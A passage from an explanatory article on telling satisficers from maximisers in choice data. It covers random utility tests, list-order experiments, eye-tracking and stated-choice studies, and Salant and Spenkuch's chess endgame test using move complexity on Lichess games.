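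No fixed distribution could produce these numbers, which is easiest to see if all four options are good enough. Adding c to {a, b} lowers the probability of choosing a by 0.01, so the search orders in which c comes before a and a comes before b have a total probability of 0.01. Adding c to {a, b, d} lowers it by 0.02, so the orders in which c comes before a and a comes before both b and d have a total probability of 0.02. But every order in the second group is also in the first, so the second group can't be more probable.

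In a random utility model, a maximiser draws a ranking from a fixed distribution at each choice and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Block and Marschak (1960) and Falmagne (1978) showed that choice frequencies fit such a model exactly when they are totally monotone. Aguiar and colleagues prove that frequencies fit a satisficer with full support and a single distribution of search orders exactly when they are totally monotone and also meet the variation and cycle conditions.

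A random utility maximiser could therefore have produced any data that this kind of satisficer produces. Each search order translates into a ranking, just as a fixed order does. If the satisficer draws an order with probability 1/12, the maximiser draws the corresponding ranking with probability 1/12.

Some choice frequencies fit random utility but not satisficing with full support, where every search order has some chance of being used. Suppose a chooser always picks a when it is available and otherwise splits evenly between b and c. A maximiser who ranks the options a, b, c half the time and a, c, b the other half would behave this way, but a satisficer with full support could not. With a single distribution of search orders, frequencies can count against satisficing and still fit random utility, but they can't count against random utility and still fit satisficing.

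If search probabilities may differ between menus, choices can be inconsistent with random utility but consistent with satisficing. Someone who chooses a from {a, b} 40 per cent of the time and from {a, b, c} 50 per cent of the time, and never chooses c, violates regularity, which random utility requires. A satisficer could choose this way by considering a first more often on the larger menu.

A threshold that depends on the menu has a similar effect. Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, characterise a satisficer with such a threshold and find the model more general than random utility. It can produce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose a and b are worth 10 and 8, and the threshold is 6 on {a, b} but 9 on {a, b, c}. Adding c then raises a's share from, say, one half to one.

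### Why full support matters

If the observer still assumes a single distribution of search orders but no longer assumes full support, satisficing becomes identical to random utility, and total monotonicity is the only condition left. Any random utility maximiser can be redescribed as a satisficer who finds every option good enough and uses each ranking as a search order. For example, a maximiser who ranks b first becomes a satisficer who looks at b first and chooses it.

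Without the full-support assumption, the observer also can't tell which options the satisficer finds good enough. Aguiar and colleagues imagine a satisficer who accepts a and b but not c or d, prefers c to d, and is equally likely to use any search order. It takes a and b half the time each when both are available, never takes c or d when a or b is available, and always takes c from {c, d}. A satisficer who accepts all four options would make the same choices if it searched in the order a, b, c, d half the time and b, a, c, d the other half. It would take c over d only because c always comes earlier in its search. The observer can't tell from final choices whether full support holds, so the assumption has to come from some knowledge of how people encounter the options.

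### A maximiser who breaks ties at random

Aguiar and colleagues concede that, even with full support, their model has another interpretation. A maximiser might examine every option and pick at random among several that tie for best. If each tied option has a positive chance of being picked and there are no ties further down the ranking, this maximiser can produce exactly the same choice frequencies as a satisficer with full support. The customer who chooses a 3/8 of the time and b 5/8 of the time may be stopping at the first acceptable book, or may be examining every book and choosing at random between two that are equally good.

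Unequal choice shares rule out a tie-breaking rule that picks each option with equal probability. They don't rule out tie-breaking altogether, because the rule can favour one option over another, and can do so differently on each menu. More repetitions would measure the shares more precisely, but would not show whether the person is breaking ties.

There is still some reason to prefer satisficing as an explanation when the variation condition holds. A satisficer's choices vary only among options it accepts, whereas a maximiser can be indifferent between options anywhere in its ranking. A person can be as indifferent between two awful hotels as between two excellent ones. The maximiser's tastes must therefore take a rather special form to match the satisficer's choices. This reason is weakest when the best options are nearly identical, such as two brands of table salt, because we would then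 expect a tie.

Aguiar and colleagues show that if ties may occur anywhere, including between options below the satisficer's threshold, the variation condition no longer applies and only the cycle condition remains. The even split between b and c when a is absent is then consistent with satisficing, because the satisficer may accept only a and be indifferent between the other two. To separate ties from satisficing, an observer has to change the options, for example by slightly improving one and seeing whether the choice shifts to it.

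### Missing menus

The recovery results assume that the observer has choice frequencies from every menu. This is rarely practical, because ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more. Aguiar and colleagues note that all the menus of two and three options are enough to recover the good-enough set, but with ten options that is still 165 menus.

With fewer menus, the variation and cycle conditions still characterise the model, but the observer can only partly identify the good-enough set. The set must include every option that the chooser sometimes but not always takes from the same menu. It can't include any option that the chooser never takes from at least one of the menus that offer it. The observer can't tell whether the remaining options are good enough.

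Suppose the observer sees only choices from {a, b} and {c, d}. The chooser varies between a and b but always takes c over d. Options a and b must both be good enough, because without ties, only search order could make the choice vary. Option d can't be good enough, because the chooser never takes it. Option c may be good enough, or it may just be the better of two poor options. Observing choices from {a, c} would settle which, because the chooser would sometimes take c if it were good enough and never otherwise. Total monotonicity doesn't help here, because its formula requires frequencies from all the larger menus.

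### Rare choices and slips

Both conditions depend on whether a probability is exactly zero, and no finite number of trials can establish that. If the chooser takes an option with probability r, the chance that it never appears in 100 independent choices is (1 − r)^100, which is 5 per cent when r is about 3 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, an option that the chooser never took in 100 trials could therefore still have a true rate as high as about 3 per cent. Three hundred trials lower the limit to about 1 per cent.

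A satisficer can rarely choose an option even though it is good enough. Suppose b is acceptable but sits on the bottom shelf, where the customer looks first on one visit in a hundred. In 100 visits, there is a 37 per cent chance that the customer never takes b. The observer would then infer that b falls short of the threshold, and might conclude that a customer who always takes a is a maximiser.

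Mistakes cause the opposite problem. If the canteen customer once points at the wrong tray and gets d, the frequency of d from the full menu is neither zero nor one, and the data violate the variation condition. A sensible observer would allow for a small rate of error, but an allowance of 1 per cent would also count the customer's one visit in a hundred to the bottom shelf as a mistake. The observer therefore cannot tell a mistake from a good option that the customer seldom meets first.

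### Pooling many choosers

Supermarkets can rarely record one person choosing from the same menu 300 times. They can easily pool single choices from 300 people, but such data are much less informative about how each person chooses. Suppose everyone in a population maximises, but half rank the options a, b, c and the other half rank them b, a, c. The population takes a and b equally often when both are available, and never takes c if either is present. These frequencies meet the variation condition, the cycle condition and total monotonicity, so they also fit a population of satisficers who all accept a and b and are equally likely to come across either one first.

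Individual records would separate these populations, because each maximiser takes the same option every time while the satisficers switch. Pooling the choices removes the record of who chose what, so we can no longer tell whether one person switched options or two people chose differently.

Differences in threshold are hard to detect in pooled data too. Suppose everyone values a at 10 and b at 8, and is equally likely to meet either first. Half the people have a threshold of 6 and take whichever they meet first. The other half have a threshold of 9 and always take a. Option a then gets 75 per cent of the choices. It would get the same share if everyone had a threshold of 6 and 75 per cent of them met a first. Boccardi Chalela proves in general that if people share a ranking and their thresholds vary independently of their search orders, the frequencies could equally have come from satisficers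 with a single threshold. The observer can learn which options some people accept, but not how many people accept them.

When people also differ in their rankings, a population of satisficers can fail the test that each of its members would pass. Suppose everyone accepts a and b, and nobody accepts c, d or e. From best to worst, half the people rank the unacceptable options c, d, e and the other half rank them e, c, d. From {d, e}, half the people take d, which violates the variation condition because nobody takes d when a or b is available. From {c, d, e}, some people take e but nobody takes d, so e appears strictly better than d. This violates the cycle condition because half the people chose d over e from {d, e}.

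Boccardi Chalela shows that two conditions still hold for populations like this, with one threshold and one distribution of search orders. The first is total monotonicity. The second, which she calls degeneracy, is that nobody chooses an option outside the always-chosen set when the menu includes one inside it. The always-chosen set now contains every option that is good enough for at least some people. Any data that fit such a population also fit one in which these options are good enough for everybody, so the observer can't learn what share of people would accept any of them.

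*A Random Attention and Utility Model* tests a broader family of explanations, in which people have different rankings and consider only some of the options. Its model assumes that the distribution of rankings is the same on every menu. It also assumes that, among people with a given ranking, the chance of considering exactly a certain set of options never rises when the menu grows. Either assumption alone fits any data, but together they can fail. Suppose a population makes these choices:

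- a every time from {a, b} and from {a, c}
- b every time from {b, d} and from {a, b, d}
- c every time from {a, c, d}
- d at least sometimes from {b, c, d}

Nobody takes b from {a, b}, so nobody there considers only b, or considers both options and prefers b. By the assumption about attention, nobody offered {a, b, d} considers only b, or considers only a and b and prefers b. Everyone takes b from that menu, so everyone must have considered d there and preferred b to it. The same argument shows that everyone prefers c to d. Anyone who takes d from {b, c, d} must therefore have considered only d. By the assumption about attention, some people should then also consider only d when offered {b, d}, but nobody takes d from that menu.

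Satisficers with a common threshold belong to this family if the joint distribution of their rankings and search orders is the same on every menu, so choices like these would rule them out. Passing the test would only weakly support satisficing, because the family also includes random utility and several models in which people overlook options. Satisficers whose thresholds or search habits depend on the menu can violate the assumption about attention, so failing the test wouldn't rule out satisficing altogether.

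In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2021) infer tastes from a related assumption, that an option's chance of being noticed never rises when the menu grows. If people with a common ranking take a more often from {a, b, c} than from {a, b}, then b must be better than a. If a were better, people would take it from {a, b} whenever they noticed it, so the rise would mean that they noticed it more often on the larger menu, which the assumption rules out. The method extends to people with different rankings who read down a list that the researcher can't see. But the extension assumes that people always consider both options when there are only two, which fails for a satisficer who likes the first and doesn't look at the second.

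Without such assumptions, an observer can still put limits on the mixture of people in a population. Epstein and Patel's theorem gives these limits as inequalities. If nothing is known about search orders, the share of choices within any set of options must be at least as large as the share of people who could only have chosen from that set.

Imagine a population that values a, b and c at 10, 8 and 3 and chooses from all three. Some people's thresholds are so high that they always take a, some people accept a and b, and some accept anything. The observer sees that 60 per cent of choices are a, 30 per cent are b and 10 per cent are c. At most 60 per cent of people can be the kind who always take a, and at least 10 per cent must accept anything, since nobody else would take c. Stronger assumptions about search narrow the range:

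| Assumption about search orders | Share of people who always take a |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 60% |
| In each group, all orders are equally likely for four fifths of the people, and the rest may use any | 12.5 to about 42% |
| All orders are equally likely for everyone | 30% |

The intermediate case uses a method Epstein and Patel take from robust statistics, in which the analyst trusts a best guess only up to a chosen degree. Boccardi Chalela also suggests that analysts might learn more about thresholds by assuming that all search orders are equally likely, but leaves that model's implications open.

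The people who always take option a may be maximisers, or satisficers whose threshold only a reaches. The figure of 30 per cent is also only as reliable as the assumption behind it. If a is at eye level and 60 per cent of customers look there first, the whole population could be taking the first thing they see.

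## What does it show if the choice changes with the order of the options?

Suppose a person takes a from the list (a, b) and b from the list (b, a). A satisficer who accepts both options and reads from the top must choose this way, but a maximiser with a strict ranking can't. An observer who knows or sets the display order can therefore tell the two apart, as long as the search follows the display.

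The ranking that reproduced a fixed-order satisficer's choices had the search order built into it, so it fails when the observer reverses the list. Knowing the order also lets the observer rule out satisficing for some patterns of choice. For example, someone who takes b from (a, b) and a from (b, a) can't be a satisficer who reads from the top. Such a satisficer would pass over the first option each time only if neither a nor b were good enough, and would then take the better of the two in both orders.

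### Choice from lists

In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) studied choosers who face lists instead of sets. Their main condition extends contraction consistency to lists. It requires that deleting an unchosen option, while leaving the rest in order, never changes the choice. They show that this is equivalent to partition independence, which requires that cutting a list in two, choosing from each part and then choosing between the two winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list.

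Rubinstein and Salant prove that anyone who meets these conditions behaves like a maximiser whose ranking may contain ties. Within each tied group, this maximiser always takes the first option or always takes the last. A satisficer fits this description because the good-enough options are tied at the top and the satisficer takes the first of them.

The proof also shows how an observer can find the whole ranking, by presenting each pair of options in both orders. If the chooser takes the same option both times, that option ranks higher, and if the chooser takes whichever comes first, the two are tied. For four lunches this needs 12 lists, and the condition then predicts the choice from all 48 lists of three or four.

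If a satisficer has a fixed threshold, order can decide only between options that meet it, and those options are always chosen over the rest. For example, an employer might grade candidates A, B or C and appoint the first one interviewed among those with the highest grade. The order of interviews then decides between two B candidates, as it would for a satisficer who found both good enough. But that satisficer would never pass over a B candidate to appoint an A candidate interviewed later, as this employer does.

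An employer who grades candidates only as suitable or unsuitable might grade every application, then appoint the earliest suitable candidate. Another might stop reading at the first suitable one. Both would make the same appointment from any list that contains a suitable candidate. A choice that changes with the order of the list can therefore rule out a maximiser with a strict ranking, but it can't show that the employer stopped searching.

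### Sequences with no end

Some lists have no last item, such as a feed of recommendations. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee study options that arrive in an endless sequence, with repeats. They require the choice rule to be computable, meaning that a program could carry it out and would always stop. An exact maximiser fails this requirement because, if the best option hasn't appeared yet, it might still appear later.

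The satisficer in Bhardwaj and Chatterjee's model examines at most k options, and takes the best of those k if none is good enough. The natural alternative is a maximiser who always takes the best of the first k.

The test depends on when the choice becomes certain. An opening stretch of a sequence settles the choice if the chooser takes the same option whatever comes afterwards. Call the stretch critical if no shorter opening part of it would do. An option is decisive if the chooser takes it from every critical stretch that contains it. For a satisficer with k of at least 2, the decisive options are the good-enough ones. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that a computable rule is a satisficing rule exactly when it meets three conditions, which all concern critical stretches without a decisive option:

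- **Sequential-α.** The chooser's pick from one stretch is also their pick from any other stretch that contains it and adds no new options.
- **Sequential-NBC** (no binary cycles). Choices between pairs don't go round in a circle.
- **Replacement.** Exchanging one non-decisive option for another doesn't reopen the choice.

Let d(M) be the option the chooser takes from stretch M, and let M and M′ be critical stretches without decisive options. Sequential-α requires that if every option in M also occurs in M′, and d(M′) occurs in M, then d(M) = d(M′). For Sequential-NBC, let M_xy be a critical stretch that contains only the non-decisive options x and y. The condition requires that if d(M_xy) = x and d(M_yz) = y, then d(M_xz) ≠ z. Replacement requires that if M is critical and has x in some place, putting a non-decisive y in that place gives a stretch that also settles the choice.

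Replacement ensures that the chooser gives up after the same number of disappointing options every time. The other two conditions ensure that the fallback choice follows a ranking. A person who always takes the third item violates Sequential-α, because they take z from (x, y, z) but x from (z, y, x).

These conditions can be tested with finite data because, as Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove, if a chooser always stops, there is some fixed position beyond which nothing affects the choice. With four options and a limit of three places, there are only 64 possible sequences for those places to check. If two or more options are decisive, the chooser isn't a maximiser of the first k. But a person who always takes the first item also passes this test, since every option is then decisive. Under the theory, this person is a satisficer who accepts everything.

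### Six orders and three choosers

An observer may want to distinguish a satisficer with some standards from a position-locked chooser, who takes whatever is in a certain place. In the running example, options a, b and c are worth 10, 8 and 3, and the satisficer's threshold is 6. The position-locked chooser here always takes the first option listed.

| Display order | Maximiser | Satisficer | Position-locked |
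|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | a | a |
| a, c, b | a | a | a |
| b, a, c | a | b | b |
| b, c, a | a | b | b |
| c, a, b | a | a | c |
| c, b, a | a | b | c |
| **First-listed option taken** | **2 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

The maximiser takes option a every time. The satisficer takes a three times, b three times and c never. The position-locked chooser takes each option twice.

The satisficer and the position-locked chooser differ only when c comes first. If the observer left c off the menu, both would take a from (a, b) and b from (b, a), and repeating the test would never tell them apart. The observer must therefore include an unacceptable option and sometimes list it first. As before, the menu also needs at least two acceptable options. If the observer can show only one list, it should be (c, b, a), because each of the three choosers would take a different option from it.

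The observer has to record which options the chooser takes from the top of the list, as well as how often. A person who maximises half the time and takes the first option the other half will, on average, take the first-listed option in four cases out of six, just as the satisficer does. But this person also chooses c in one case out of six, and the satisficer never does.

### Bracketing the threshold

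The choices from the six orders show only that the threshold is above 3 and at most 8, but an observer who can vary the value of the first-listed option can narrow this range. Suppose the list has two options, a test option followed by one worth 10. If the satisficer passes over a test option worth 5 but takes one worth 6.5, the threshold is above 5 and at most 6.5. Each further trial at the midpoint halves the remaining range.

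The second option has to be better than the test option. If the list were (5, 3), the satisficer would find nothing good enough and fall back on 5, which would look like acceptance.

A maximiser also passes over poor options and takes good ones, so a switching point alone doesn't reveal a threshold. The observer should make the second option better or worse and find the switching point again. The table gives the value at which each chooser starts to take the first-listed option. The last column is for a chooser who examines the whole list but exchanges the option they are holding only for one worth over 4 more. Rubinstein and Salant describe this kind of bias among their examples.

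| Value of second option | Maximiser | Satisficer | Holder with a bias of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The satisficer's switching point stays at 6 however good the second option becomes, because a satisficer who accepts the first option never looks at the second. The other two choosers' switching points rise as the second option improves, while a position-locked chooser has no switching point.

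The extra trials can distinguish the biased holder from a satisficer. With a second option worth 10, the holder seems to have a threshold of 6. The holder also makes the same choices as the satisficer in all six orders of a, b and c, despite looking at every option. Suppose an option e, worth 13, is added. From (b, a, e), the holder keeps b when a arrives, then exchanges it for e. If the observer deletes b, the holder keeps a and never exchanges it for e. Deleting an unchosen option like b can't change the choice of a satisficer whose threshold is fixed.

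Simon expected thresholds to rise when good options are easy to find, which would make the range estimated for the threshold less precise. If all the lists with a second option worth 20 come last, a satisficer who has seen many of them may have become more demanding. Showing the lists in random order reduces this problem. When nobody knows the values, the observer can vary something people care about, such as the price of the first-listed lunch, and express the threshold as a price.

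### Other reasons for an order effect

Order may carry information about quality. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of search results, where a high position can reflect popularity or relevance. Suppose a canteen customer believes that the cook lists the best lunches first, and so adds 6 to the value of the first lunch, 3 to the second and nothing to the third. From (b, a, c), b scores 14 and a scores 13. From (c, b, a), c scores 9, b scores 11 and a scores 10. The customer compares every lunch and takes the one that seems best, yet makes the satisficer's choice in all six orders. The observer can shuffle the list in front of the customer, so that position no longer gives a reason for the bonuses. If the order effect disappears, the customer was using position as evidence. If it remains, the observer can still check whether the switching point moves with the second option, as it would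 for a customer who adds these bonuses.

As with choice frequencies, a maximiser who is indifferent between a and b can look like a satisficer, in this case by taking whichever comes first. The observer can break the tie by slightly improving one of the two options, which should then go second in the list. A maximiser who notices the improvement will choose that option, while a satisficer will take the first option without seeing it.

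If the search doesn't follow the display, the test usually errs the other way. Not everybody starts at the top. Suppose the satisficer reads from the bottom. Over the six displays they still take a three times, b three times and c never, but they never take the first-listed option. They take b from (a, b, c) and a from (b, a, c), and an observer who assumed they read from the top would count these choices as refuting satisficing. A satisficer who ignores the display and always checks option a first would take it every time and look like a maximiser. A choice that doesn't change with the order is therefore weak evidence of maximising unless the observer knows how the person searches.

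### Evidence from eye tracking

Researchers can record the search order instead of assuming one. In *A Satisficing Choice Model*, Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012) used a visual conjoint experiment, tracking where participants looked as they chose among displayed products that differed in several features. In their model, a product is satisfactory only if every feature is acceptable, so a low price can't make up for an unacceptable feature. They estimated search and evaluation together and found that participants' opinions of the products influenced where they looked next.

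The results strongly supported the satisficing stopping rule. The model also predicted held-out choices better than a standard multinomial logit, a maximising model that adds random noise to each option's value. But a standard logit ignores the order in which people look at products, so outperforming it is weaker evidence for satisficing than outperforming a model in which people take the best product they have seen.

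In *A simple satisficing model*, Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022) point out that participants in the same experiment sometimes kept looking after they had found a satisfactory product, perhaps to confirm their choice. That departs from the strict definition of a satisficer, but it would change the final choice only if they switched to something better rather than going back to the first satisfactory product.

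The evidence from very fast choices is less clear. IESE Insight describes an experiment in which Reutskaja and colleagues gave hungry people three seconds to choose from 4, 9 or 16 familiar snacks. According to *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, a probabilistic version of satisficing fitted the results best, but Sandorf and colleagues describe the choices as only partly consistent with satisficing.

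### Evidence from stated-choice surveys

Most surveys of consumer choice don't record where people look, so researchers have to assume a search order. *Accommodating satisficing behavior in stated choice experiments* (Sandorf and Campbell, 2019) uses a 2010 online survey of 343 people in the Republic of Ireland. Each person made 12 choices between two trays of chicken fillets, with the option of buying neither. The trays differed in food testing, traceability, animal health standards, origin and price.

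Sandorf and Campbell assumed that people read from left to right and checked each person's choices against 944 satisficing rules, such as taking the first tray from Ireland. A satisficer who found no acceptable tray would buy neither. About 14 per cent of people followed at least one rule through all 12 choices, and the Irish rule alone accounted for over 8 per cent. One of the 944 rules was to accept any price on offer, which means always taking the left-hand tray. Nobody followed that rule throughout, which is some evidence that these people weren't choosing by position alone.

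When the rule had to hold for only four choices in a row, the share rose to between 52 and 58 per cent. People may change their rules as they learn or get tired, but shorter runs are also easier to match by chance.

Adding the satisficers improved the model's fit, as measured by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed choices. A gain of one unit means that the model makes those choices about 2.7 times as probable. The gain over a simple logit was 330 units, but Sandorf and Campbell acknowledge that some of this gain came from treating each person's 12 choices as connected. The gain was 190 units over a maximising model that also connected each person's choices and allowed for two groups with different tastes.

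In the simple logit, which allowed for the trays' features, people were no more likely to choose the left-hand tray than the right-hand one. Sandorf and Campbell suspect that there were too few satisficers and too few trays for an order effect to show. The evidence of satisficing was weaker under the assumption that people read from right to left. But some of the 14 per cent may simply have had a very strong taste for Irish chicken. Such a person chooses differently from a satisficer only when both trays are Irish and the right-hand one is better.

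Sandorf and colleagues later ran an experiment to control the search order. They asked adults in the United Kingdom to choose among bottles of wine, with "none of these" always available. Three groups saw all the bottles at once, while a fourth clicked a button to reveal up to nine bottles one at a time. The bottles were drawn at random for each person, so a bottle's position was unrelated to its quality, although people may have assumed otherwise.

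In their model, option j is good enough with probability q_j = 1/(1 + e^(τ − v_j)), where v_j is its estimated value and τ is the threshold. A person stops at option j if it is good enough and every earlier option fell short, which has probability q_j(1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_{j−1}). If nothing is good enough, the person chooses as a maximiser in a logit model would. A person with a very low τ always takes the first option, and one with a very high τ is a maximiser, so changing τ alone can produce all three choosers in the six-order table. In an example with five options and a middling threshold, the chance of choosing the best one is 89 per cent if the list runs from best to worst and 8 per cent if it runs from worst to best.

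The crucial comparison is with a maximiser who prefers certain positions in the list. Sandorf and colleagues represented this preference with position constants, which add a fixed amount for each position to the value of the option shown there. The table shows how much satisficing improved the log-likelihood with and without these constants.

| Display | People | Choices | Gain without position constants | Gain with position constants |
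|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bottles at once | 554 | 4,774 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 bottles at once | 541 | 4,652 | 56.8 | 1.4 |
| 9 bottles at once | 518 | 4,437 | 186.2 | 0.002 |
| Up to 9, one at a time | 424 | 3,691 | 2.6 | 27.0 |

When people saw all the bottles at once, satisficing seemed to explain their choices much better than maximising did, especially with nine bottles. Almost all of that advantage disappeared once the maximising model allowed for people preferring some positions to others. The choices depended on position, but they gave no reason to favour satisficing over a liking for the left-hand side as the explanation. Sandorf and colleagues also note that their assumption that people read from left to right is least plausible for the longest lists.

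When people revealed the bottles one at a time, a gain of 27 units remained. In over a quarter of all choices, people took the last bottle they had revealed even though they could have revealed more, as a satisficer would. But about a fifth of the group never revealed a bottle, and their choice of "none" could mean that they were satisfied with it or that they weren't interested in the task.

Even for this group, which model is best depends on how heavily one penalises complexity. Under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises it mildly, satisficing with position constants is the best of the models that Sandorf and colleagues fitted to these choices. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises it more heavily, the plain maximising model with neither a threshold nor position constants is narrowly best, scoring 7,521.5 against 7,524.6 for the closest satisficing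 model (lower is better).

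## Can mistakes among options of known value reveal satisficing?

Tests that vary the display order are hard to interpret unless the observer knows how people search. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) propose a test that doesn't require this knowledge. The observer must know the options' values, and some options must be harder to evaluate than others. The test is based on what people choose instead when one good option becomes harder to evaluate. They applied it to hundreds of millions of chess moves and rejected maximisation. The paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, replaces their 2022 working paper *Complexity and Choice*, which used a different test on the same games.

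### What happens when one good option gets harder to evaluate

In Salant and Spenkuch's model, every option has a true value and a complexity. The chooser doesn't know the value and relies on a score, an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The average score rises with the true value, and the scores of complex options are more spread out.

The satisficer examines the options in a random order and takes the first whose score exceeds its threshold, u\*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an option of value v passes with probability Φ((v − u\*)/σ). Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. As the error grows, this probability moves towards one half from either side:

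| True value of the option | Chance of passing, σ = 0.5 | Chance of passing, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 above the threshold | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 1 below the threshold | 0.02 | 0.31 |

When a satisficer rejects a good option, it keeps looking, so the options that come later in its search are more likely to be chosen. Making one good option more complex therefore leads the satisficer to choose all the others more often.

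A noisy maximiser scores every option with some error and takes the one with the highest score. Among several equally good options, the highest score usually goes to one that has been overestimated, and the option with the widest spread of errors is most often overestimated by a large amount. Suppose ten options are each worth 1 more than the satisficer's threshold. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for all ten, both choosers take each option 10 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the standard deviation for one of them rises to 1.

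| Chooser | Takes the complex option | Takes each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| Noisy maximiser | 44% | 6.2% |

The shares of the other good options are better evidence than the complex option's share, which can mislead. Suppose a maximiser chooses between a complex good option and an alternative of known value, worth exactly 1 less. The alternative then works like a satisficer's threshold. As the standard deviation of the error in judging the complex option rises from 0.5 to 2, the maximiser's chance of choosing it falls from 98 to 69 per cent, as a satisficer's would.

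Salant and Spenkuch prove that making one option more complex never raises how often a maximiser chooses any option at least as good as that one. Their proof also covers maximisers who consider only part of the menu, if they consider at least two options and complexity doesn't affect which ones. The 2022 test covered only maximisers who evaluate every option. It compared good options within a single menu, where such a maximiser should choose the more complex ones more often and a satisficer less often.

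This satisficer differs slightly from the one defined earlier, because if no option passes, it takes the last one it examined instead of the best. Salant and Spenkuch say that taking the best option would bring satisficing closer to maximising, but that searches which exhaust the menu become rare quickly as menus grow. The prediction also requires the threshold to be below the average score of a good option. If the threshold is higher, the prediction reverses, so the test can't tell a satisficer with a very high threshold from a maximiser.

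### Chess positions with known answers

Computers have solved chess endgames with up to six pieces by working backwards from every possible checkmate. The results show whether each legal move wins, draws or loses if both sides then play perfectly. In one position in the working paper, White has 23 legal moves, of which three win, ten draw and ten lose. The winning moves lead to mate in 19, 21 and 47 moves.

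These numbers of moves are Salant and Spenkuch's main measure of complexity, which they call depth. They are counted as if the winning side mates as fast as it can and the losing side resists for as long as it can. Drawing moves have no depth because they don't lead to a forced mate. In the published paper, Salant and Spenkuch added a second measure, width, which is the number of replies open to the opponent after the move. Both measures are proxies for the number of continuations a player would have to check, which was too large to compute for billions of moves.

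The choices come from Lichess, a free chess website. Salant and Spenkuch took all rated games between human players from January 2013 to August 2020 and kept the endgame positions that offered at least one move that was winning and at least one that wasn't. They dropped each player's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions so that only experienced players remained. That left about 227 million choices by 237,000 people, from menus containing 4.6 billion moves in total.

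The average menu had 20.6 legal moves, 15.5 of them winning. Players chose a non-winning move about 6 per cent of the time, roughly a quarter of the rate expected from random choice. Most of these games were fast, with a median of one second per move. People can't be expected to examine twenty moves in a second, so the results for slower games and smaller menus matter more than the overall error rate.

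### Does complexity cause errors?

The test assumes that depth and width make moves harder to evaluate. Salant and Spenkuch checked this in 2023 with an online experiment that was not in the working paper. They recruited 3,966 online chess players and showed each up to 25 endgame positions with one move highlighted. The players had 5 to 45 seconds to say whether the move was winning, drawing or losing. Each correct answer earned a ticket in a raffle for gift certificates.

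Players misjudged 31 per cent of winning and losing moves. The error rate rose by 0.62 percentage points for each extra move of depth. With drawing moves included, it rose by 0.37 points for each extra reply of width. When Salant and Spenkuch compared only moves by the same piece in the same position, the effects rose to 1.07 and 0.47 points. Width is the weaker measure, and among Lichess users it had no clear effect on errors once depth was taken into account.

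Players in the experiment judged a move rather than choosing one, so the results don't depend on how they choose. But the results can't show that errors are equally likely in both directions, as the model assumes. Winning is the best of the three answers, so every wrong answer about a winning move is an underestimate. Errors on complex winning moves could therefore mean that players' ratings of them vary more, or that players rate them lower on average.

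### The estimates

Salant and Spenkuch isolated the effect of one move's complexity by comparing positions that matched in their numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves and in the depths of all the other winning and losing moves. They also controlled for lasting differences between players. When estimating the effect of width, they compared only moves of the same depth.

Players took a winning move less often when it was more complex. An increase of one standard deviation in depth, about 18 moves, lowered its share of choices by 13.9 percentage points, from an average of 16.7 per cent. The same increase in width lowered it by 1.7 points if calculated from the published coefficient, although the paper's text gives 3.9. Losing moves showed the opposite pattern, with one standard deviation of extra depth raising a move's share by about 0.2 points, from an average of 0.5 per cent. Satisficing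 predicts both results, but they don't exclude maximising, since a noisy maximiser is also more likely to choose a bad option when it is hard to evaluate.

The decisive estimates are those for the other winning moves. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often players chose one of them when a given winning move became more complex. If players maximise, none of these numbers should be positive.

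| Positions | One more move of depth | One more reply of width |
|---|---|---|
| All with at least two winning moves | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| No drawing moves | 1.52 | 0.81 |
| Leaving out the simplest winning move | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Every winning move complex | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Ten or fewer legal moves | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| Long time limits | 1.78 | 0.67 |

All twelve estimates are positive and far larger than their standard errors. The effect of depth is at least as strong in small menus and slow games, so neither a lack of time nor too many moves to consider explains it. The effect falls by almost four fifths when the simplest winning move is left out, which suggests that much of it comes from players finding an easy win.

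A strong average effect could come from a minority of players, so Salant and Spenkuch repeated the test for each of the 61,337 people with at least a thousand choices in the data. The estimate was positive for more than 97 per cent of them on either measure of complexity, and significant at the 5 per cent level for more than 80 per cent. A separate set of international tournament games gave similar results. Of twenty estimates, sixteen were significant and had the same sign as on Lichess, and the other four were inconclusive.

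The 2022 test supports the same conclusion. Within a single menu, players were about 30 percentage points more likely to take the simplest winning move than the most complex one.

### Skill, time and the mix of moves

The working paper also treats skill as the amount of complexity a player can handle without error, so skill should matter only when the moves exceed that amount. About 1.5 per cent of the choices came from players with official titles, such as grandmaster. The average mistake rate was 6 per cent. In comparable positions, titled players' rate was 0.8 percentage points lower than untitled players', and grandmasters' was 1.1 points lower. In the raw data, titled and untitled players did about equally well until even the quickest win was about thirty moves away.

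Players also made fewer mistakes in slower games, especially when every winning move was deep, and titled players gained more from the extra time. (Whether players spend their thinking time well is a separate question. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, found that faster decisions by professionals went with better performance.)

The number of available moves hardly affected the mistake rate when the proportions of winning, drawing and losing moves stayed the same. Adding a drawing move raised the rate by 0.8 points, while adding a losing move raised it by only 0.2, presumably because a drawing move is easier to mistake for a winning one than a losing move is.

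These findings fit satisficing, but they don't help separate it from maximising. Skill and time reduce errors of evaluation, which should improve choices under either procedure. The effect of menu size doesn't help either. If the menu doubles and its mix of options stays the same, a satisficer who searches in random order is no more likely to make a mistake, and neither is a maximiser in a standard logit model.

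### Which maximisers survive the test

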